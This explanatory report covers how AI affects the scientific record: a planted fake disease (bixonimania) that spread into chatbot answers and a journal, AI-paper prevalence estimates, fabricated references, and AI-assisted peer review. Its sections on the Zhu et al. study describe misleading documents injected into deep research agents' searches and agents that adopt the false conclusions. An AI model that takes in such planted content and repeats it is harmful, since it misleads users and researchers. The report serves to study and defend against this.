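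Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, which made the false sources easy to find. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned blue light.

Osmanovic Thunström mentions both Common Crawl and live internet access as ways false information can reach a model, but the experiment doesn't separate them. The timing suggests that the April answers came from live search, because the posts were at most a few months old and developers usually need longer than that to collect data, train a model and release it. Later answers could have come from either route. Repeating the questions with search switched off would have helped to show which.

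The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus, which in November 2024 published a study of 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical term for dark circles around the eyes. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) wrote in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". Their data may have made the claim seem plausible, since patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones.

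Cureus retracted the study in March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. The citation shows that a planted falsehood can spread from preprints into a journal, but not that AI caused the spread, since the researchers could have found the preprint with an ordinary search engine.

### Feedback through retrieval

Osmanovic Thunström believes the journal citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. If so, retrieval strengthened the false claim, and no model had to be retrained. A chatbot finds a false preprint, a researcher cites it, and the next search returns a journal article that seems to be separate evidence for the claim, even though the article relies on the preprint.

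Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how false documents affect deep research agents, which are AI systems that plan a search, read sources and write a report. They created 5,933 misleading documents for a set of standard research tasks. They tested DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models, as well as Google's Gemini Deep Research. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion.

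The failure rate varied widely with the design of the system and the stage at which the false document entered. It also depended on how authoritative the source seemed and how the document presented its claim. The document's position in the search results made little difference, and neither did adding more false documents.

This suggests that one false paper in a respected journal may do more harm than many copies on obscure websites. It also fits Osmanovic Thunström's account, since the Cureus article added only one document but gave the claim a journal's authority. Limiting the number of AI-written papers would therefore give little protection against a single convincing one.

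Language models consistently classified the documents as misleading when Zhu and colleagues had them check, yet agents could still adopt the false conclusions during a long task. A model that can spot a false document when asked doesn't necessarily check every document it reads. Defences applied before and after the agents' research reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. The researchers therefore recommend checking evidence whenever it enters an agent's working notes or final report.

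### Retracted papers in AI answers

Thelwall (2025) warns in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* that a model may take in a paper together with its retraction notice and later repeat the findings without the notice. Retractions should otherwise make the check easier, because someone has already identified the problem.

Thelwall's team asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers, 30 times each. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that none of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or a serious concern. The model rated most of the papers highly, as "world-leading" or "internationally excellent". It mentioned that a study was part of a controversy in only five cases.

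The researchers deliberately didn't ask whether the papers had problems, because ordinary users wouldn't. The test therefore shows only whether the model gives a warning unprompted, not whether it could have identified the retractions if asked.

Konradin Metze and colleagues did ask, as Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications:

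- 50 were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptionally large number of retractions.
- 50 were papers by Boldt that journals had not retracted.
- 32 were by other researchers called J. Boldt.

With this list, a chatbot can't succeed just by associating the name Boldt with misconduct. The chatbots did not reliably identify the retracted papers, and they gave different answers when the researchers repeated a prompt.

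The problem appeared less often in ordinary question answering. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The test covered only 21 papers, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

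OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with much stronger models, so these figures don't describe current systems. But if a journal retracts a paper after the developer has collected the training data, even a stronger model can get that information only through search or later training.

### What a correction has to reach

A retraction changes the status of a paper, but a wrong answer may depend on a model's parameters or on an old copy in a search index. The remedy therefore differs by route:

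| Cause of the wrong answer | What would correct it | Effect of a retraction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive training erased a fact | Retrain on archived text that states it, or let the model look it up | None, because no false paper is involved |
| The model trained on a false paper | Retrain without the paper, or train further on corrections | None on a model that already exists |
| Live search found a false paper | Remove the paper from the index or attach the notice to it | Helps only if the search system picks it up |

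When a model has lost a fact, the hard part is noticing that it is missing. Search can supply the fact only if the user or the model searches for the right thing, and an obscure method may have a name that neither would try.

Removing a false claim from training data is hard. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter that deleted every text containing "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense. A model can learn from those articles that the phrase is an error, so a developer would do better to keep them and remove or label only the papers that use the phrase as if it were real. The developer would first have to find those papers in datasets as large as Common Crawl, which runs to millions of gigabytes.

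False claims are fastest to correct when a model uses live search, because a developer can update the search index without changing the model. The correction has to cover every copy of the paper, including copies on other websites that carry no retraction notice, and every other paper that repeats the claim. The preprint server took down both bixonimania papers, but the Cureus paper that repeated the claim had to be retracted separately.

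## How much AI-written work is published and how good it is

The bixonimania preprints show how far a planted claim can spread, but one case isn't enough to estimate how much unreliable AI-written work the scientific record contains. Some researchers estimate how many papers contain AI-written text, and others look for specific faults, such as references to papers that don't exist.

The estimates of AI text are based on wording, which can't show whether anyone checked a text. People often quote them as measures of slop, but they include sound papers that careful authors had a chatbot translate and leave out chatbot nonsense that someone rewrote by hand.

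### Marker words

Most later estimates start from two 2024 studies. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues) looked for words that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the second study, estimated what mixture of human and AI text would best explain the wording of 1.1 million papers.

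Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) extend the Kobak group's earlier method in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They use a list of 379 marker words, from the conspicuous "delves" to the ordinary "these", and compare each word's actual frequency with the frequency projected from 2018–2022. In December 2025, 50 percent of biomedical abstracts contained "these", against an expected 33 percent, so AI must have affected at least 17 percent of the abstracts.

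That gap is too low an estimate, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained the word anyway. Let $q$ be the observed share of papers with the word, $h$ the expected share in human writing, and $\beta$ the share of papers written with AI help. Even if every AI-assisted paper contained the word,

$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{q-h}{1-h}$$

For "these", this gives 0.17/0.67, or about 25 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues then count papers that contain at least one word from a large set. If nearly every AI-assisted paper contains a word from the set, the bound is close to the true share.

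For full biomedical papers, they estimate 19 percent in 2023, 52 percent in 2024 and 77 percent in 2025, reaching 89 percent in December 2025. Earlier estimates were much lower. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) lists Kobak and colleagues' figure for 2024 as at least 13.5 percent of abstracts, and uses Gray's own marker words to estimate about 12 percent of all journal articles that year.

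The larger set makes the estimate sensitive to the human baseline, which is the share of human-written papers that contain a marker word. In the set that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, 83 percent of papers contained a marker word in 2022, and 95 percent did in 2025. Their estimate of 68 percent AI use implies a human baseline of about 84 percent. If authors had picked up some of these words from reading AI text, and the baseline were 90 percent, the estimate would fall to 50 percent. The researchers tested their method on simulated papers, but they treated the human baseline as known, so the test didn't check whether their baseline was right.

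Authors can also lower the estimate by avoiding marker words. Gray reports that several of these words stopped becoming more common in spring 2024, just after researchers had publicised them as signs of AI.

The 89 percent figure is a share of papers, and the estimated share of text is lower. When Holzwarth and colleagues took a random 255-word passage from each paper, their estimate for December 2025 was 40 percent. It was 68 percent for passages from the Discussion section and 32 percent for passages from the Methods.

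### Mixtures and detectors

A mixture estimate needs samples of both human and AI writing. Suppose a word occurs in 1 percent of human sentences and 11 percent of AI sentences. If it occurs in 3 percent of sentences in new papers, AI wrote about 20 percent of them. But researchers have to generate the AI samples with their own prompts. If the prompts that authors use produce the word in only 6 percent of sentences, the true share is 40 percent.

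This problem has affected real estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two mixture studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 gave figures of 18 and 35 percent. Gray lists later figures from Liang and colleagues of up to 22 percent for computer-science preprints and 9 percent for Nature-portfolio journals by September 2024.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, checked Liang's method on computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022, when authors had almost no access to chatbots. The method attributed 13.1 percent of review papers and 1.9 percent of other papers to AI. They corrected their later estimates for these false positives, which assumes that the error rate has stayed the same.

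They also used Pangram, a commercial detector trained on examples of human and AI writing, which flagged none of the old papers. A detector classifies each text instead of estimating the share of AI writing in a whole collection. But the result depends on which part of a paper it is given. Of the computer-science papers Pangram flagged from the title and abstract, it flagged only 58 percent from the full text.

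Detectors have had particular trouble with mathematics. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed passages from papers written before ChatGPT and had 15 language models fill the gaps, which gave them matching human and AI versions. Extracting text from a PDF mangles formulas, and on text extracted this way the detector Pangram 4 caught only 32 percent of the proofs that leading models wrote. Even after the researchers adjusted its threshold, it caught 66 percent.

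Their own detector, SnapJudge, classifies text from an image of the page. It caught 92 percent of AI-written proofs and 93 percent of AI-written prose, at a threshold that flags 1 in 1,000 human passages. That error rate is low enough to estimate how much AI text a field contains, but relying on it to judge individual authors is risky. If errors were independent, a human-written paper of 100 passages would have almost a 10 percent chance of at least one false flag. Even when a flag is correct, it doesn't show whether AI found the proof or only worded it.

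### What authors disclose

Authors could state what a paper's wording can't show, such as whether AI translated the paper or drafted it, but few do. Gray found 1,551 articles from 2024 that disclosed AI use, among about 2.6 million in the database Web of Science. If AI was used in 10 percent of the 2.6 million, only about 1 in 170 of the articles that used it disclosed it.

Some nondisclosure is legitimate, since many publishers don't require authors to disclose copy-editing. Gray also cites a Springer Nature survey in which researchers said they had left about half of their AI use undisclosed. Disclosures probably also understate how often people use AI to generate text. In one study, about 80 percent of disclosures mentioned proofreading or editing and only 3.5 percent mentioned text generation, which surveys suggest is more common than that.

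### Estimates by field

| Field | Period | Estimated AI share | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 2025 | 77% | Full papers with any sign of AI help | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Computer science | 2025 | 20–25% | Titles and abstracts | Elazar and Antoniak |
| Physics | 2025 | 10–12% | Titles and abstracts | Elazar and Antoniak |
| Statistics | 2025 | 10–12% | Titles and abstracts | Elazar and Antoniak |
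| Mathematics | 2025 | 1–3% | Titles and abstracts | Elazar and Antoniak |
| Mathematics | August 2026 | 23% of prose, 18% of proofs | Passages flagged by SnapJudge | Huang and colleagues |

The ranges for 2025 cover both the mixture estimate and the detector. (For computer science, Elazar and Antoniak's text also gives higher detector rates than their paper counts imply.)

Most of the gap between biomedicine and computer science probably comes from how the studies measured AI use. A marker word can appear in many places in a full paper, and one that AI added while polishing a sentence counts as much as a generated page. For biomedical abstracts alone, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 53 percent in 2025.

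The detector figures are better for comparing fields. Elazar and Antoniak's counts imply that Pangram flagged about 0.3 percent of mathematics papers in 2023, 0.8 percent in 2024 and 3 percent in 2025. Computer science had already reached 2.6 percent in 2023, so mathematics was about two years behind. Mathematics has since caught up quickly, although part of its jump to 23 percent in August 2026 may come from a better detector and from counting passages instead of abstracts.

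### Output per author

AI might change how much scientists publish as well as how they write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law) between January 2018 and June 2024. They left out core AI research, which was growing for other reasons.

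To identify AI users, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the first paper whose abstract scored above a threshold. They then compared each adopter's monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

AI adoption was associated with a rise in output of 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN. The rise was larger for researchers who probably write in a second language. It ranged from 43 to 89 percent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24 to 46 percent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to first language, but we would expect this pattern if AI mainly saves writing time.

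The study can't show that AI caused the increase. A researcher who has just finished several projects has more to write up, and may start using a chatbot for that reason. Contaldi (2026) also summarises a published challenge to the way the study dates adoption. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of human abstracts. An author who posts one paper in a month then has a 5 percent chance of being counted as an "adopter", while one who posts four has a 19 percent chance. Adoption dates therefore tend to fall in productive periods, and output afterwards can look high even if AI made no difference. According to Contaldi, the method finds a positive effect when critics assign adoption artificially.

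Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date may depend on output, and report that they still found the association in many alternative analyses. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

They also found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Their complexity score rises with longer sentences and longer words, and they used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough sign of research quality. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

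AI-assisted papers would therefore have misled an editor who took elaborate prose as a sign of a careful author. The researchers conclude that complex AI language often disguises weak work. It's also possible that referees mark down papers that sound like a chatbot, or that less experienced authors leave more of the writing to AI. The reversal comes from comparing AI-assisted papers with one another, so it can't by itself show that they are worse on average than other papers.

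### More papers, from more people

Contaldi counts arXiv submissions by field instead of trying to detect AI-written text. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8 percent a year from 2022 until November 2025, close to the historical rate. Growth then rose sharply, soon after companies released models that can work on long tasks with little supervision. An AI agent gathered the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft of the paper under Contaldi's direction.

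This could be consistent with the findings of Kusumegi and colleagues, whose data end in June 2024. If one author in ten had adopted AI by then and those authors each wrote 36 percent more, the total would have risen by less than 4 percent, which is easy to miss in a count that grows by 8 percent a year.

Mathematics changed the most. Submissions, excluding papers also listed under computer science, rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. About two thirds of the increase came from more authors rather than more papers per author, and single-author papers rose by 70 percent within a year.

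The timing and a comparison within particle physics both suggest that AI agents contributed. Annual growth in theoretical work, which consists largely of calculation and writing, rose from 4 percent in 2025 to 22 percent in 2026, while growth in experimental work fell from 14 to 11 percent. But another of Contaldi's measures, the excess over each field's earlier trend, was about the same for both. Also, in the one survey he found, mathematicians used a popular AI coding agent less than researchers in other fields did, so willingness to use such tools doesn't explain which fields grew most.

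AI-written text does not account for all the growth either. In August 2026, mathematics submissions were 79 percent above the previous August, so the increase made up about 44 percent of that month's papers. SnapJudge flagged only 23 percent of the prose and 18 percent of the proofs as AI-written. Some authors may have used AI to find results and then written the papers themselves, and some of the growth may have nothing to do with AI.

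### Papers made from a template

Some of the clearest evidence of poor quality comes from papers based on public health data. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes health records that anyone can analyse. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes large numbers of papers that use these records to relate one health condition to one factor. Nature's *AI linked to explosion of low-quality biomedical research papers* (2025) reports that Suchak's team analysed more than 300 papers, all of which seemed to follow a similar template.

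Each paper may look reasonable on its own, with real data and a standard statistical test, but the same data allow a great many such papers. A dataset with 50 conditions and 100 possible factors offers 5,000 pairs to test. As with the 100 laboratories that tested a useless treatment, chance alone would produce positive results, about 250 at the usual 5 percent threshold, and someone could publish each one. A researcher who reported all 5,000 tests could apply a much stricter threshold, but a reader who sees only one paper doesn't know how many other pairs people have tested.

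Complex conditions also rarely depend on a single factor. If poorer people eat worse and suffer more from depression, a paper that compares only diet and depression may find a link that income explains.

Chatbots make such papers quicker to write, and Suchak and colleagues worry that paper mills will exploit datasets that AI can easily process. But a shared template and a sudden increase in their number don't prove that AI wrote any particular paper, since ordinary statistics software can run the same tests. In an accompanying article, Byrne and Stender (2025) note that similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed procedures at some journals. These papers are better described as slop than most text that a detector flags, because the research itself is flawed.

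### Invented references

An invented reference is a more direct sign of slop than a marker word because it shows that the authors didn't check at least one source. The rest of the paper may still be sound.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers searched for each cited title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Such searches always miss some real sources, so they counted only the increase in missing titles over the rate from before chatbots. By August 2025 the increase was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 1.91 percent on SSRN and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They estimate a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025.

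The invented references were spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few worthless ones. Papers with few authors had more of them. Peer review removed few of them. When the researchers traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85 percent of the invented references were still there.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a team led by Maxim Topaz confirmed 4,046 fabricated references in 2.47 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many fabricated references in the same archive for August 2025 alone.

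The definitions explain much of the difference. Topaz's team tried to identify individual fakes, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated a total without deciding which references were fake. Practical Neurology also notes that the Topaz audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, which many invented references would lack. Topaz's team estimated how many of the references it flagged were really fake, but not how many fakes it missed.

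Both audits show that the problem is growing. In Topaz's audit, 1 in 2,828 papers had a fabricated reference in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Conferences on AI and computing have the same problem:

- At NeurIPS 2025, the detection company GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 accepted papers, about 1 percent of those it scanned, as *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) recounts. Three to five referees had reviewed each paper.
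- At the main conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found about 300 affected papers out of 17,842, or 1.7 percent.
- In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers.

The computing-education audit started with 464 suspicious references but counted fewer than one in ten as invented after a conservative check by hand. Software often misreads references in PDFs, and a garbled title looks like a fake one. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier finding that 17 percent of references in AI survey papers could not be traced, because such errors had inflated the figure. Audits without a manual check or a baseline from before chatbots are therefore unreliable.

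None of these figures include cases where a real paper is cited for claims it doesn't contain. Zhao and colleagues consider this fault more widespread than invented titles and much harder to detect.

### A wrong criterion in Physics Letters B

A paper can also be wrong in its central idea even when its references are real and its author is a named expert. In late 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu published a paper in Physics Letters B whose main idea came from GPT-5. The paper concerned linearity, a basic feature of quantum mechanics. Linearity means that if a system starts in a combination of two states, each part evolves as it would alone, and the result is the combination of the two outcomes. The paper proposed a criterion for whether a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics could be compatible with relativity.

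Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the criterion tests the wrong property. It checks whether the Hamiltonian, which determines how a system changes over time, is local, meaning roughly that distant places don't interact directly. The result is the same whether or not the theory is linear, so the criterion can't rule nonlinear theories in or out. Oppenheim adds that the physicists Gisin and Polchinski identified the correct criterion 35 years earlier.

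The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* describes how Hsu has one model propose an idea and a second model check it. He warned that a model is like a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, explains that the two models go back and forth until they agree, and praises Hsu for being open about how he worked.

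If Oppenheim is right, the second model repeated the first one's mistake, and the journal's review evidently missed it too. Oppenheim discusses the paper in a blog post called *We are in the era of Science Slop*, but "slop" describes it poorly, because Hsu tried to check the idea and disclosed his method. The paper is better described as an expert's mistake that came from a model. It is also a single case, so it doesn't show how often AI-assisted physics is wrong.

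### Sound results and better English

Other physicists have had better results. The Harvard Gazette (2026) describes how four physicists, including Harvard's Andrew Strominger, worked with OpenAI's models on a problem that one of them had expected the AI to fail to solve. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. Before publishing the solution, the physicists spent a week going through it and checking the calculations by hand, rather than leaving the final check to a second model.

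*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) collects similar cases from mathematics, physics, biology and other fields, and records where the model helped and where it fell short. OpenAI took part in both projects and had an interest in their success. Selected cases show that AI can contribute to sound research, but not how often it succeeds.

For many authors, the main benefit is help with English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI was used in 72 percent of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, compared with 37 percent from countries where most are. Before ChatGPT, the two groups differed clearly in how often their papers used the marker words, many of which are uncommon English vocabulary. By 2025 that difference had almost disappeared. Referees now have less reason to mark down sound work for awkward English.

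Kusumegi and colleagues also found that adopters cited a wider range of work. They were 12 percent more likely to cite books, and the papers they cited were slightly newer and no more famous than before. This is encouraging for rare material, although the citation findings, like the output figures, are limited by the problem of dating adoption.

### Volume, average quality and older fraud

The number of papers can rise while average quality falls, even if no existing author does worse work. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 800 are sound. AI then helps people write 500 more, of which 300 are sound. The field now has 1,100 sound papers instead of 800, but the share that is sound has dropped from 80 to 73 percent, and the number of unsound papers has doubled.

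There is strong evidence that the volume of papers has risen, at least in mathematics, but much weaker evidence that average quality has fallen, because nobody has checked a random sample of papers from before and after chatbots for errors. Signs of AI use can't replace this check, because they appear in most recent biomedical papers.

Some fraud that people now associate with AI is older than chatbots. *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences*, a report by Agricola, Heller and colleagues (2025) for two international mathematical bodies, draws on research into paper mills, predatory journals and "citation cartels" (groups whose members cite each other to raise their rankings). One of its sources is a 2021 paper on "tortured phrases", the strange wording produced when software replaces technical terms with synonyms to hide plagiarism.

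This history makes retraction rates hard to interpret. Gray cites a finding that journals may retract papers with AI marker words at almost twice the rate of other papers. Careless use of AI could explain the difference, but so could paper mills switching from synonym software to chatbots, which write better English. In that case, the share of fraudulent papers might not have changed.

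## How the scientific record becomes harder to use

A fall in average quality is only one way in which a rapid rise in the number of papers can harm the people who use them. Knowledge loss can happen through at least four processes, and counts of AI-written papers don't measure any of them:

| Process | What happens | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Sound papers become a smaller share of what readers find | Experts check random samples of papers from different years and find fewer sound ones, or specialists take longer to find a known result |
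| Reviewer overload | Referees have less time or expertise for each paper | Referees catch a smaller share of planted errors than they used to |
| Narrowing | Researchers crowd into fewer topics and methods | The range of topics in a whole field shrinks, compared with similar fields that use AI less |
| Less learning | People take answers from AI and learn less themselves | People who have relied on AI do worse without it than similar people who haven't, and add less to shared sources |

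### Why readers can lose while sound papers increase

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, of which 300 are sound. Its referees pass 90 percent of the sound papers and 20 percent of the unsound ones. AI then makes papers easier to write, and submissions double to 2,000, of which 350 are sound. If the referees work exactly as well as before, the journal's output changes as follows:

| | Before | After |
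|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sound submissions | 300 | 350 |
| Sound papers accepted | 270 | 315 |
| Unsound papers accepted | 140 | 330 |
| Sound share of accepted papers | 66% | 49% |

The journal now publishes 45 more sound papers than before, but they are harder to find. A reader who has time for 50 of its papers and can't tell in advance which are sound used to find about 33 sound ones and now finds about 24. The reader would have to read about 67 papers to find 33 sound ones again. The share of the journal's sound papers that the reader sees falls from about 12 to 8 percent, because the reader finds fewer of them and the journal publishes more.

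Readers lose nothing if they can quickly pick out the sound papers. They could read only familiar authors, but they would then miss sound work by newcomers, and Contaldi's counts suggest that most of the recent growth in mathematics comes from additional authors.

Stricter refereeing would also help. To bring the share of accepted papers that are sound back to 66 percent, referees would have to pass only 10 percent of unsound papers instead of 20, while handling twice as many submissions. If the extra work makes them less careful, the share falls further. For example, if they pass 85 percent of sound papers and 30 percent of unsound ones, only about 38 percent of accepted papers are sound.

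### The load on reviewers

Submissions to ICML, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. ICLR, a similar conference, received 19,814 submissions for 2026 and needed about 80,000 reviews, or about four per paper, according to *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026). If ICML also needed four reviews per paper, its 17,886 reviewers had to write between five and six each on average. ICML required qualified authors to serve as reviewers, so the pool grows with the number of submissions, but this doesn't guarantee that the reviewers are experienced.

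NeurIPS ran the AI-text detector Pangram on the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track. In 273 of them, Pangram found AI-generated text in every passage it examined, although this doesn't mean that AI wrote every word.

These figures measure reviewers' workload, not the quality of their reviews. A better test of quality is to plant errors in papers and count how many the reviewers catch. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. This suggests that peer review can be a weak check, but a single experiment can't show whether it has become weaker.

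AI could take over some of the work of peer review. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on papers with planted errors, 177 in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning. The best systems caught 71 percent in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning. Another system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, caught only 41 percent in astrophysics. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and a useful reviewer also has to avoid false alarms.

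Another conference, AAAI-26, tried official AI reviews, all produced in less than a day. A survey about them got 5,834 responses, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But people can find a review helpful even if it misses the main error, so checking whether reviews catch planted errors is a stronger test than a survey.

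### Reviews that AI wrote

Everyone knew which reviews at AAAI-26 came from AI, but reviewers at other conferences may use a chatbot without telling anyone. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) describes how the company behind Pangram used its detector to sort the ICLR 2026 reviews into five levels, from fully human to fully AI-generated. The detector labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

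The company sells the detector, but it also tested the detector on reviews from 2022. It labelled none of them as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, so false alarms on purely human text can't explain the 21 percent.

Reviews that people write themselves and then have a chatbot polish are a more serious source of error. The 2022 reviews include no such cases. Polishing changes the wording but not the reviewer's judgement, so a detector that relies on wording may count these reviews as AI-generated. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews in which this often happened.

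Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, therefore built a detector that also uses a review's content. It has several AI models review the same paper and measures how closely their points match those in the review being checked. AI models tend to raise the same points as one another, while human reviewers raise more of their own. Duarte and colleagues warn that the detector in Emi's analysis may give similar scores to polished human reviews and generated ones, so the 21 percent could include some polished human reviews.

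In tests on reviews of known origin, Duarte and colleagues' own detector, Sem-Detect, mistook fewer than 3.5 percent of polished human reviews for AI-generated ones. But when they set it to allow one false alarm per 1,000 human reviews, it missed about a quarter of the AI-generated ones. It was also trained on the output of only four models, and reviewers may use others.

*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) applies a different detector to ICLR reviews and reports that the share of AI-generated content rose every year from 2022 to 2025. This trend is clearer than the exact percentages, which deserve little trust because the researchers report the detector's accuracy only on the 320 reviews used to train it, where it made no mistakes.

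Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores. Using AI only to polish a review shouldn't change its score, so Emi concludes that reviewers are leaving the judgement to AI. That is plausible, but a reviewer who knows little about a subject might both score generously and ask a chatbot for help.

Some authors believe that nobody read their work. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* describes a team that withdrew its ICLR paper after four rejections. The team said the reviews asked for experiments already in the paper. It had an obvious interest in blaming the reviewers, and human reviewers also overlook things.

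#### An experiment with two rules

The ICML 2026 organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two rules on AI use, to test whether the rules affect decisions. One rule banned language models altogether. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper.

The rule made almost no difference to the acceptance rates (27.0 and 26.5 percent) or average scores (3.31 and 3.32) that Kim and colleagues report. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5 to 7 percent longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher.

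But many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive rule admitted a forbidden use. The detector Pangram classified only 52 percent of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37 percent under the permissive rule. The ban allowed grammar checkers, which may explain part of the gap between the survey and detector results. The experiment therefore compares two rules, and is weaker evidence of what would happen if reviewers stopped using AI. Similar acceptance rates also don't show that reviewers accepted the right papers.

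#### Four reviews from one chatbot

AI reviews can weaken peer review even if each one is as good as a human review, because they tend to make the same points. Suppose each of four human referees has a 30 percent chance of finding a particular error. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 76 percent. If all four instead paste the paper into the same chatbot, which has a 50 percent chance of finding the error, and it gives them all the same answer, the chance stays at 50 percent, although the editor still sees four reviews.

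Three human referees and one openly labelled chatbot review would do better than either group, with an 83 percent chance, if the chatbot's mistakes are independent of the referees'. An editor can arrange this only if they know which reviews came from AI.

### More papers on the same topics

Referees judge papers one at a time, so they are unlikely to notice if a whole field is crowding into a few topics. The largest study of such crowding is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature published in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, but leaves out mathematics and computer science.

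The researchers trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify papers that use AI. It found 310,957, or 0.75 percent of the total, and its classifications matched those of human experts well on a sample. Most of the study period predates chatbots, and the most common methods include support vector machines, an older way of classifying data, and neural networks for analysing images. Language models also appear, but Hao and colleagues call their results for the years since 2023 preliminary. Their method misses papers whose authors used a chatbot for the writing and didn't mention it. The study is therefore mainly about AI as a research tool and provides little evidence about AI-written papers.

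For individual scientists, AI use went with success:

| Measure | Scientists who use AI, compared with those who don't |
|---|---|
| Papers per year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Time until they first lead a project | 1.37 years shorter |

The researchers measured the breadth of topics with software that places each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They drew equal-sized batches of papers with and without AI and measured how much of the space each batch covered. Median coverage was 4.63 percent lower for the AI batches. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

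Papers that cite the same earlier paper sometimes cite one another too. They did so 22 percent less often when the earlier paper used AI. Some of the papers that built on AI-assisted work were very similar but did not cite one another, which suggests that researchers were repeating each other's work without knowing it.

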